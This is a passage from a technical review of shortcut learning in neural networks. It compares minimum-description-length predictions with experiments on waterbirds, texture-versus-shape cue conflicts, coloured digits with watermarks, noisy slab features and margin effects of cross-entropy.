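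For real networks, availability can be measured by how closely a labelling lines up with the kernel's top eigenvectors. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels on waterbirds and on a dataset of faces. This comparison is partly circular, because the shortcut labels were chosen based on the trained network's predictions. In a cleaner test, on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

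### Equally predictive features and the volume of parameter space

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared visual features using images of simple shapes that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set these four features always change together, so each predicts the label perfectly and a network can use any of them. The test images recombine the features. Suppose small red squares form the first class, medium-sized green triangles the second and large blue ellipses the third. A network that uses size will put a small blue triangle in the first class, one that uses shape will put it in the second, and one that uses colour will put it in the third.

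Fully connected networks and vision transformers relied almost exclusively on colour. ResNet20 also relied mainly on colour, but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little over ten random initialisations. When the experimenters removed colour as a usable cue, the networks relied mainly on scale instead. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three alone accounted for the networks' accuracy, so they were probably also using unlabelled features.

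To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked at parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. They first trained a network to use a particular feature by giving it data in which only that feature predicted the label. Then they moved its weights a random distance and retrained it on data in which all the features agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even from far away, while the others increasingly switched to colour as the distance grew. The researchers estimated that the region of parameter space leading to colour was the largest, followed by those for shape, scale and orientation. This order matches ResNet20's preferences, except that shape and scale are swapped.

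Scimeca and colleagues connect this to Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis's work on random weights, which bounds the probability of obtaining a function f roughly as

p(f) ≲ 2<sup>−aK(f)+b</sup>,

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants. The inequality makes complex functions rare, but it does not make every simple function common. It also describes weights drawn at random, so applying it to trained networks requires the further assumption that training tends to end in the larger regions.

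For K, they used the number of parameters in the smallest version of ResNet20 that could fit a feature's labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried could fit orientation, so it needed more than 273,000. This order matches the network's preferences, but with only four features, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

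The researchers call their measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, but they counted parameters in one family of convolutional networks. The two measures can differ greatly. A programmer can compute an ellipse's orientation from its pixel positions in a few lines of code, yet orientation required over 200 times as many parameters as colour. The parameter count may predict the network's choices so well because it reflects what is hard for that architecture.

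### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known example of a network favouring an easy feature, a preference for texture over shape, is now disputed. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's did 22.1% of the time.

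This preference could come from predictivity as well as availability, because texture is a very good guide to the labels in ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues made texture less predictive by replacing the textures in ImageNet with the styles of random paintings. When they trained ResNet-50 on these images without changing its architecture, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

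Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, counter that the mixed pictures have texture in the background as well as on the object. Texture therefore has a larger footprint than shape, the kind of advantage that influenced ResNet-18 in the experiment with circles and squares. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake that supports this. As the experimenters faded the background texture, networks classified more by shape. Burgert and colleagues add that the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

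In their own experiment, they remove one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. Cutting a picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffling the squares destroys local shape (the parts of an object). An edge-preserving filter smooths away texture. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.3 | 97.9 |
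| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 75.8 | 94.9 |

A network that recognised objects by texture alone should have coped well with the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the two columns are not directly comparable, because they measured that the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares. Networks for satellite images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

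In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original mixed pictures were hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues made a new set with clearer, separate pictures of shapes and textures. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this set, compared with 0.77 on the old one. The new set uses categories that people and networks recognise easily from one of the two features, which probably pushes the result towards an even split. Because it shows the features separately, it tests whether a network can use each one, but not which it would follow when they conflict.

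So the 2018 result no longer supports the simple claim that texture is easier than shape for convolutional networks. This removes an exception to decodability as a measure of simplicity, since Hermann and Lampinen had found shape easier to decode than texture in untrained networks.

### A larger object does not need a longer program

In the experiment with circles and squares, ResNet-18 relied more on the circle when the circle was larger. Description length in an ordinary programming language does little to explain this. A program that follows the circle has to find it, read its colour and compare the colour with a threshold, and the same program works for any size of circle. A program that follows the square is about as long.

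However, a large circle also makes a cruder rule accurate. A program could average the colour of the whole image without finding any shapes, and the larger the circle, the better that average would reflect its colour. Enlarging an object therefore doesn't change the program for the original rule, but it can make a shorter program accurate.

This explanation is harder to apply to the experiments with amplified numbers, because the features lie along random directions and a plain average would not pick out either of them. To use the weaker core feature, a program has to cancel a signal 64 times as strong, which takes roughly six more bits of precision, since 2<sup>6</sup> is 64. Using only the shortcut feature instead of only the core feature would save those six bits but cause about 160 more errors in 3,200 examples. A learner that weighed program length against errors would be very unlikely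 to favor the shortcut feature, yet the trained networks did.

Simplicity can also be defined relative to the network, using a language in which strong signals and large objects have short descriptions. This is legitimate because the choice of language is free. Prequential code length, which adds up a learner's losses on new examples during training, puts this definition into practice. Under it, "the network prefers simple rules" means that the network prefers rules with short descriptions in that language. The rule it learns may not have the shortest program or look simple to a person.

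## When is a shortcut the right choice under a simplicity prior?

Marty and colleagues use a calculation to defend a learner that settles for a background rule. The calculation requires only a language for describing rules, which gives each rule a length in bits, and each rule's error rate on the training distribution.

### Bits for the rule and bits for its mistakes

The calculation applies the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which chooses the rule that minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given the rule. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents this version, the *two-part code*, as the earliest and simplest form of MDL. Here, a sender has N pictures with their labels, and a receiver has only the pictures. The sender transmits a rule, then whatever else the receiver needs to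 recover every label.

If a rule gives the correct label a probability p, encoding that label takes a further −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time should give its answers a probability of 95%. Each label it gets right then takes 0.074 bits and each one it gets wrong takes 4.32 bits, an average of about 0.286 bits per label. A rule that is always right can give its answers a probability of 100%, so its labels take no further bits.

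The expected total for a rule with length L and an average cost of c bits a label is

L + N · c.

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, so a longer, more accurate rule starts out more expensive and eventually becomes cheaper. The *crossover size* is the number of examples at which this happens:

N* = (L<sub>general</sub> − L<sub>shortcut</sub>) / (c<sub>shortcut</sub> − c<sub>general</sub>).

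Suppose the shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while the general rule takes 500 bits and is always right. The general rule is 450 bits longer, but it saves the 0.286 bits per label needed to correct the shortcut's errors, so it becomes the better choice after about 1,570 examples. The table also includes the option of listing the labels without a rule, which takes one bit per label if there are two equally common classes.

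| Examples | List the labels | 50-bit shortcut | 500-bit general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 64 | 500 |
| 500 | 500 | **193** | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | **336** | 500 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 623 | **500** |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,482 | **500** |

With fewer than about 70 examples, even the shortcut saves less than the 50 bits needed to describe it. Marty and colleagues accept this and call memorisation the rational solution when there are too few data for any structured rule to save more bits than its description takes.

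The crossover size depends heavily on the shortcut's accuracy. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, it takes only 0.081 bits to encode each label, so the general rule needs about 5,570 examples to overtake it. The general rule never overtakes a shortcut that is right 100% of the time, as in the main slab experiments.

A 2<sup>−L</sup> prior would make the same choice. Bayesian updating multiplies a rule's prior weight by the probability it gave to the observed labels, and here the product is 2<sup>−T</sup>, where T is the total number of bits. The rule with the shortest total therefore ends up with the most weight. Once the totals are equal, another 35 examples shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000 on average, so the idealised learner switches rules quite abruptly. The timing of the switch depends on chance, because a sample of 1,570 examples could easily contain nine more or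 nine fewer exceptions than expected, which moves the switch by about 130 examples.

The crossover size also depends on the language used to describe the rules. If another language stated the general rule in 225 fewer bits without changing the shortcut's length, the crossover size would halve.

For the waterbirds, correcting the background rule's 240 mistakes takes about 1,370 bits. A rule based on anatomy is therefore better under MDL only if it is less than 1,370 bits, or about 170 bytes, longer than the background rule. It seems very unlikely that a program could find a bird among raw pixels and judge its beak and feet in so little extra space, although with a network already trained on other pictures, part of that description adds no length. So with this dataset and an ordinary programming language, the background rule is probably the right choice under MDL.

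One could object that anatomy is what distinguishes birds, so a learner that classifies them by background has a false belief about the world. Grünwald replies to a general form of this objection. He says that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple rules are more likely to be true, and that the rules it selects get more complex as data accumulate. In his example, noisy points follow an exponential curve and the learner can choose only polynomials. MDL picks a low degree at first, then increasingly higher ones, and its polynomials converge on the true curve. His reply seems right for new data from the same source, but like the counting argument for short rules, it doesn't cover a change of source.

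### When more data make the general rule lose

So far, more data has only helped the general rule. Marty and colleagues point out that this may not continue, because the general rule may not be the most accurate rule on the training distribution. They consider data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or camera traps, where the relation between some features and the label varies between environments. A learner that can identify which environment a picture came from can use the relation that holds there. It will predict the training labels better than a learner that uses only features that work everywhere, but it may fail in a new environment.

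If 2% of the training labels in the example are wrong, the general rule still gives the right answer every time, but it doesn't match those labels, so encoding the labels with it now takes an average of 0.141 bits each. A third rule, 3,000 bits long, identifies the clinic each picture came from and uses that clinic's pattern of mistakes to predict every label, including the wrong ones. The general rule gives a shorter total encoding than the 50-bit shortcut after about 3,100 examples, but the 3,000-bit rule gives the shortest after about 17,700.

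Marty and colleagues call the two ends of this range N<sub>min</sub> and N<sub>max</sub>. In their Scenario A, the general rule competes with a simple shortcut, and this competition sets N<sub>min</sub>. In Scenario B, the general rule competes with a more complex rule that depends on the environment, which sets N<sub>max</sub>. The complex rule is also a shortcut by the definition used for the waterbirds, but it is a long one, so the preference for simplicity protects the learner from it. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes act as a form of regularisation.

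The window can also be empty, meaning that no amount of data from that source would make the general rule give the shortest total description. If the clinic-reading rule took only 700 bits, it would overtake the 50-bit shortcut at about 2,270 examples, which is fewer than the general rule would need. The learner would then go straight from one shortcut to the other.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

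Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks follow this pattern, using a task in which they could set how complex and how predictive each feature was. The network had to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. The images came from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST with 280,000 examples. The digit's shape determined the label, except that they flipped a chosen share of the labels at random.

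Each picture also belongs to one of two environments. In one, pictures labelled "low" are green and those labelled "high" are red. In the other, the colours are reversed. If one environment supplies three-quarters of the pictures, colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time, but it is no help in predicting it when the environments are equally common.

The last feature is a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns, so the watermark identifies the environment but gives no information about the label by itself. But a network that has identified the environment can determine the label from the colour. This works even for flipped labels, because the experimenters choose the colour after flipping them. To reach this accuracy, the network must learn which of the 2K patterns belong to which environment.

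| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the digit | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy of colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy of watermark and colour together | no watermark | 100%, with K = 50 |
| Predicted order as the data grow | colour, then digit | digit, then watermark |

To predict the switches, the experimenters needed each rule's length and its average loss per label. They couldn't write the rules down, so they trained networks to follow them. For each rule, they built a training set in which they shuffled every property except the one the rule uses. Only that property could then predict the label, so a network trained on this set had to follow the rule. They measured the network's average loss per label on held-out pictures from the original task, in which all the features are intact.

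### Pricing a rule by the losses of a learner

The length of the rule is harder to measure. One crude measure is the number of bits needed to store the network's weights, but this gives figures that are far too large. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculated that a two-part code with weights stored at 32 bits each would need more than 8.6 million bits to send the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images, whereas sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits.

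Blier and Ollivier got much better results with *prequential coding*, which never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on an architecture, a starting point and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first few labels without a trained model. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat this until the receiver has every label, so the receiver also ends up with the trained network. Blier and Ollivier needed only 4,100 bits for the MNIST labels, with a network that reached 99.5% test accuracy.

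That total covers both the labels and the network. To isolate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if the sender had used the final network from the beginning. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p<sub>N</sub> the final one. The estimated description length is

L ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> [−log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) + log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>N</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)].

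The number of bits needed to learn a rule is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against the number of examples. If a learner guesses at random for 500 examples, losing one bit on each, and then suddenly predicts perfectly, learning the rule took 500 bits. If it had needed only 50 examples, learning the rule would have taken 50 bits.

Retraining after every example would take far too much compute, so the experimenters retrained at a limited number of training set sizes, with gaps that grew exponentially. Because each point on the curve still required training a network from scratch until it converged, they used a small fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and deliberately simple pictures.

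They also allowed for partly learned rules. A network that has seen few digits may recognise some rough shapes without being able to read all handwriting, and this partial rule is shorter to describe but less accurate than the full one. They therefore cut off each learning curve at a series of points and treated each cut as a separate candidate, with its own description length and number of bits needed to encode each label. At each dataset size, they predict that the network will learn the candidate with the lowest total description length for the rule and the labels together.

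### Predicted and observed switches

Marty and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the intact pictures, using different amounts of data. They then ran the shuffling test on one feature at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy. The observed switch is the dataset size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other.

In Scenario A, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had more. In Scenario B, they relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermark as the number of examples grew. Both switches happened at the dataset sizes the calculation had predicted.

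The experimenters then added noise to the colour, which made networks stop using it sooner. Adding noise to the digit in Scenario B likewise made them stop using the digit sooner, and larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch to the watermark. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where the two are equal, so the predictions were not all off by the same factor.

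The networks differed from the idealised learner in one respect. They shifted gradually from one feature to the other and used both for a while, whereas the idealised learner drops one entirely when it adopts the other. Marty and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of their framework, which considers only rules that use separate sets of features. Near a switch, the rule the idealised learner would prefer may well be a mixture that uses part of the complex feature and the still-useful part of the simple one. They acknowledge that in real tasks many features are partly predictive and hard to separate, so there may be no single dominant feature and no sharp switch to predict. In the waterbirds task, for example, the background and the bird each help predict the label, so a good rule for the training distribution would use both.

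Some evidence from real data suggests that adding data can encourage shortcuts. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks on combinations of four chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. In 43% of settings, a network trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than one trained on data from a single hospital. They attribute this to image artefacts that reveal the hospital, because knowing the hospital helps predict the disease when it is more common in one than in the other. This resembles Scenario B, but adding a hospital changes the training distribution as well as its size, so the result does not establish whether more data from an unchanged source would have the same effect.

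### Does the agreement show a preference for short programs?

Marty and colleagues estimate the description length of the colour rule and the digit rule from how quickly a small network learns each one separately. They then predict which rule the same kind of network will use when it can learn either. In their account, a simple model is one that the learner acquires from few samples, and description length depends on the learner, whose design may contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task.

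If the watermark had been ten pixels wide instead of one, the program for reading it wouldn't have been any longer, as with the larger circle. But the network would presumably have learned it from fewer examples, and the predicted and observed switches would probably both have come earlier. So a network that responded only to how conspicuous a feature is could produce the same 0.976. Varying the number of watermark patterns doesn't show whether program length or conspicuousness is responsible, because adding patterns both lengthens the program and slows the learning.

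*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that prequential code length also depends on the learning algorithm and includes no penalty for the complexity of the model, which the sender never transmits. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the length of the learning algorithm must be added to give an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the data. This does not change the crossover size, because the added length is the same for both rules.

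Subtracting the code length of the labels can also make the estimate too high or too low, because both the total and the part subtracted can be longer than the true shortest descriptions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which uses the same estimate to measure how much structure a dataset contains, calls it "not rigorous". The paper also tests a more rigorous code, built by training a student network on examples generated by a teacher. This usually gives a smaller figure than the prequential estimate, though the two correlate well. The correlation is some reassurance about the ranking of rules, but the crossover size depends on the actual difference in bits.

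In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support the estimate with a proof. They show that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected excess cost is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. That length is measured in a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces when the labels vary, so the bound still depends on the learner.

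The experiment is still informative despite this objection. Each rule's difficulty was measured in networks that could learn only that rule, but the predictions concern networks that could learn either. The predicted switch could have failed to appear, because a network that had already fitted most of its labels by colour might never have learned to use the digit. The result supports the claim that these small networks trade accuracy against difficulty at roughly the rate a two-part code prescribes, when difficulty is measured by their own learning speed. Showing that they prefer short programs would require a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on how fast they learn.

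*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, trained on small prediction tasks. In one task, each training sequence is a series of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the next ball. A memorising predictor stores the contents of all D urns and infers which urn the balls came from. A generalising predictor estimates the colour proportions from the balls drawn so far, so it also works for urns it has never seen. The memorising predictor is more accurate on training sequences, but its description gets longer as D grows because it has to store every urn's contents.

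They estimated the complexity K of each predictor by writing it as ordinary code with its data, running several standard compression programs on it and taking the smallest result. Nothing in this procedure measures how fast a transformer learns. Their formula for the log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps is

γN<sup>1−α</sup> · ΔL − ΔK<sup>β</sup>,

where ΔL is the generalising predictor's extra loss and ΔK<sup>β</sup> is the difference between the two complexities, each raised to the power β. With α at 0 and the other two constants at 1, this is the two-part comparison again, apart from the choice of units. The formula closely matched the networks' behaviour, with a mean R² of 0.97 in one of the three tasks and similarly high scores on other measures in the other two.

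The networks also followed Scenario B. For intermediate numbers of urns, they behaved like the generalising predictor early in training and like the memorising one later. Each training step used newly drawn sequences, so longer training also meant more data from the same source, and this extra data made the networks lose their ability to handle new urns.

This is better evidence for a preference that tracks program length, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' own predictions. The exponent β sets how strongly complexity is penalised, and it fell as the networks were made wider, so compressed code size alone doesn't determine the penalty. They also assume a simple relation between program complexity and the difficulty of implementing a predictor in a transformer, which they consider a crucial limitation. They compared only two predictors, and the memorising one necessarily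 includes a long list. A harder test would compare a short program that is difficult for the network to implement with a longer one that is easy to implement.

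## When do networks keep a shortcut that a simplicity prior would reject?

Those experiments could not show an excessive preference for simplicity, because networks that relied on the perfect linear feature could ignore the slabs without losing accuracy on the training distribution. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature noisy and left the slabs perfect, so a network that ignored the slabs would make mistakes even on the training distribution.

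### A noisy linear feature beside perfect slabs

Each input has one linear feature and 49 7-slab features. For nine examples in ten, the linear feature works as before. For the rest, its value falls at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A threshold at zero gets half of these right, so the linear feature has a predictivity of 95%, while each slab feature has 100%. (A formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two proportions, but the networks' accuracy fits only this version.)

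Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples. For each size, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight penalty and momentum, with up to 10 million updates per run, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation data. The networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data. Shuffling the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to 50%, and they did not depend on the slabs. When the noisy feature was removed, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached about 100% accuracy.

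Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. About 4,000 of the 40,000 examples lie in the noisy band, and a threshold at zero gets about 2,000 of them wrong. A network with 99.8% training accuracy gets only 80 wrong, so it must have memorised most of the exceptions, which didn't improve its accuracy on new data. A heavier weight penalty prevented this, but accuracy was 95% on both training and test data, so these networks hadn't learned the slabs either.

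### The cost of each rule

To compare the two rules under MDL, suppose a code describes each rule by a direction in the input and a list of cut points along that direction, and that the direction takes the same number of bits for both. The linear rule needs one cut point and the 7-slab rule needs six. At 10 bits per cut point, the slab rule's description is 50 bits longer.

The slab rule predicts every label correctly, so it needs no extra bits for corrections. The linear rule can assign full probability to the correct label outside the noisy band and even odds inside it, so it needs one bit for a tenth of the labels, or 0.1 bits per label on average. The linear rule's description is 50 bits shorter, so the slab rule should give the shorter total after about 500 examples. A stricter count would include a second cut point in the linear rule to mark off the band, which lowers the crossover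 to 400 examples. With 40,000 examples, the linear rule needs 4,000 more bits for the labels, which far exceeds the 50-bit difference in description length.

The assumed 10 bits are fairly generous. The gaps between slabs are 0.2 wide in a range of 2, so 3.3 bits are enough to place a cut point in the right gap. But the slab rule might need its direction stated more precisely, which would make the rule longer.

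| Assumption | Extra length of the slab rule, in bits | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 bits per cut point | 17 | 170 |
| 10 bits per cut point | 50 | 500 |
| The same, plus 2 more bits for each of the 50 numbers in the direction | 150 | 1,500 |
| Learning speed, if a network guesses for 4,000 examples and then knows the slabs | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Learning speed, if it guesses for 10,000 examples | 10,000 | 100,000 |

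The last two rows use the measure that Marty and colleagues used for coloured digits, ignoring the small amount that learning the linear rule would add. These rows are hypothetical because Shah and colleagues report that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, but they don't report the minimum. The nearest figure is from their work on adversarial training, where a network learned 7-slab features perfectly from 6,000 examples. That dataset was easier, with 20 numbers per input and wider gaps between the slabs. The crossover size could therefore well be above 40,000, in which case keeping the noisy feature was the correct choice under this measure.

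Whether the networks made the wrong choice therefore depends on the kind of code. They did under a code that describes cut points, and the slab rule's extra length would have to be 80 times the estimate to change that conclusion. The published results don't show whether they did under a code based on learning speed.

### Margins and the loss function

Sometimes a network keeps a shortcut even though the general rule is just as short. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed such a case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using inputs of 300 numbers. One number equals the label, +1 or −1, so it predicts perfectly. Another, the shortcut, is 10 times the label in 90% of the training examples and −10 times the label in the rest. The other 298 are random noise.

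A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples fitted all of them. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. Its accuracy on new data from the training distribution was therefore about 84%, lower than using the shortcut alone (90%) or the perfect feature (100%).

Description length doesn't explain why a network would keep the shortcut. Both rules are equally short, since each only has to specify one of 300 positions, but encoding the shortcut's mistakes would take about 470 more bits over 1,000 examples. A simplicity prior that gave all positions equal weight would reject the shortcut after a few exceptions.

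Puli and colleagues attribute the result to the margin. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the scores after every answer is right. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, its weights then approach the direction of the *max-margin* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 in favour of the right answer. Because the shortcut's values are ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature but adds only a hundredth as much to that sum.

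The shortcut gets a tenth of the examples wrong, but the classifier can fit these through their noise. If training adds a little of an example's own noise to the weights, that example's score rises in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d. Other examples' scores change only by order √d, because their noise is unrelated. With enough noise inputs and few enough exceptions, a classifier that uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions' noise needs smaller weights than one that relies more on the perfect feature. The paper proves this for a sufficiently large shortcut, even when there are fewer weights than examples.

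If the margin causes the problem, a loss that doesn't reward larger scores should reduce it. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that push every example towards the same margin. In their linear task, when there are fewer inputs than examples, only the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. On waterbirds, the four losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two seeds. They also helped on photographs of faces and online comments.

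These results suggest that the loss contributes to shortcuts in realistic tasks, though many errors remained. Lim and colleagues had less success with a similar penalty on large outputs, and their decision boundary still leaned towards the large clusters. Other settings also affect ordinary training, whose worst-group accuracy on the faces changed by more than 20 points with different learning rates and weight penalties.

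It is less clear that margins explain the noisy slab result. The networks there also used the shortcut for most examples and memorised many of the rest, but the theorem compares two linear features, and a slab is not linear. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. The slab networks' long training shows that a network can keep neglecting the better feature, but Puli and colleagues are right that calling this simplicity bias doesn't explain it.

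### The geometry and statistics of the training data

A preference for large margins doesn't always produce a shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start with a dataset in which each input has only two numbers, one that equals the label and one that usually agrees with it. The inputs lie at the four corners of a rectangle, and the max-margin classifier ignores the unreliable number, even if that number agrees with the label 99% of the time.

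Real examples differ in difficulty, which can lead a max-margin classifier to keep a shortcut. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, the weights had to grow as they added examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases. Suppose the background matches the label in most training pictures. A classifier can fit this majority with a small weight on the background, and then needs only modest weights on the object to fit the few exceptions. Using the object alone would require larger weights, so the max-margin classifier uses both. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*.

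Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions through the object alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. If the background feature is +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, so an example that scored 1 is misclassified. When the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper bound is zero.

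Even without a geometric skew, the majority of examples can make the network rely on the background, an effect called *statistical skew*. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so the average update follows the majority and increases the weight on the background. Later updates correct this, but they become smaller as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to the object's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In the four-point data, the leftover weight is mostly harmless because it changes an answer only if the background feature becomes stronger at test time.

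Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks by making two copies of each picture, one with an added feature that agreed with the label and one with the feature reversed. They duplicated the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added feature, with both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

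A simplicity prior gives no obvious reason for this change. With m disagreeing pictures, a rule based only on the added feature leaves 2m bits of labels to encode in the balanced set and about 4.8m bits in the lopsided one, so duplication increases the number of bits needed with that rule. The change may instead occur because a network that can't yet recognise every picture does better on the lopsided set if it uses the added feature for the pictures it can't recognise. This explanation doesn't work for the four-point data, because the reliable number there is simply the label.

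The theorems cover linear classifiers on tasks designed to be easy, so they don't cover the slab features. The researchers who proved them expect shortcut learning to have other causes in harder tasks.

### Features that starve others of gradient

A feature that a network learns early can prevent it from learning others, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named *gradient starvation*. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has little further effect on the weights. With cross-entropy and two classes, an example with a score of 5 in favour of the right answer has about one seventy-fifth of the effect it had at a score of 0. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a network of 500 hidden units and two-dimensional data. After a small shift of the points allowed a straight line to separate the classes, the network used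 only the horizontal axis.

This explanation accounts well for the slab experiments with a perfect linear feature, where soon no example has much effect on training. With the noisy feature, the 4,000 or so examples in the band still have large losses, and the network could learn the slabs from them. But the other 36,000 contribute very little, so the network may in effect have only 4,000 examples to learn the slabs from, fewer than the 6,000 that were enough on the easier dataset. It can also memorise that many. If this guess is right, networks trained on 4,000 examples of the slabs alone should fail to learn them too.

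### A test for failure

All three explanations concern the way training works, and none of them refers to the length of a rule. To find out whether a particular shortcut is a failure, one has to calculate what a learner with a simplicity prior would have done:

1. Choose a code for rules before training. Do not use the network's learning speed or its eventual choice to set the lengths.
2. List the candidate rules, including memorising the labels and combining several features. For each one, add its length to the bits needed to correct its errors at the planned number of examples.
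3. Record how many bits separate the best rule from its rivals. This is how far another code would have to differ to change the result.
4. Train the network and shuffle one feature at a time to see which rule it uses.

A network departs from the simplicity prior when it uses a rule with a longer total description length than the one the prior favors. In the main slab experiments the network uses the rule the prior favors, and it probably does in the waterbirds task too. The total for the network's rule is about 4,000 bits longer on the noisy feature and about 470 bits longer in the linear task with the enlarged shortcut. Networks also departed from the prior when amplified features led them to choose the less predictive cue.

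Someone could always propose a code in which the neglected rule is longer. More data would resolve this, because a simplicity prior based on any fixed code that can express the more accurate rule will favor that rule once there are enough examples. The same is true of a code based on learning speed, provided the network can learn the rule at all. Training the slab networks on several million examples would therefore be more informative than arguing further about the results from 40,000. If the networks still relied on the noisy feature, it would be very hard to attribute this to a simplicity prior.

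A network may fail the test because of the quantity that training minimises. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied a simple formal language, a set of strings defined by a precise rule. The correct network was an optimum when they minimised description length, but not when they used the usual objectives, even with penalties on large weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that penalising large weights differs from penalising description length because a small weight can still hold a lot of information if it has many digits. This may partly explain why heavier weight penalties did not lead networks to the slabs.

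Optimisation can also fail when the objective is right. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained transformers to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained the networks to minimise total description length, using a code in which weights take fewer bits to encode if they cluster around a few shared values. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights.

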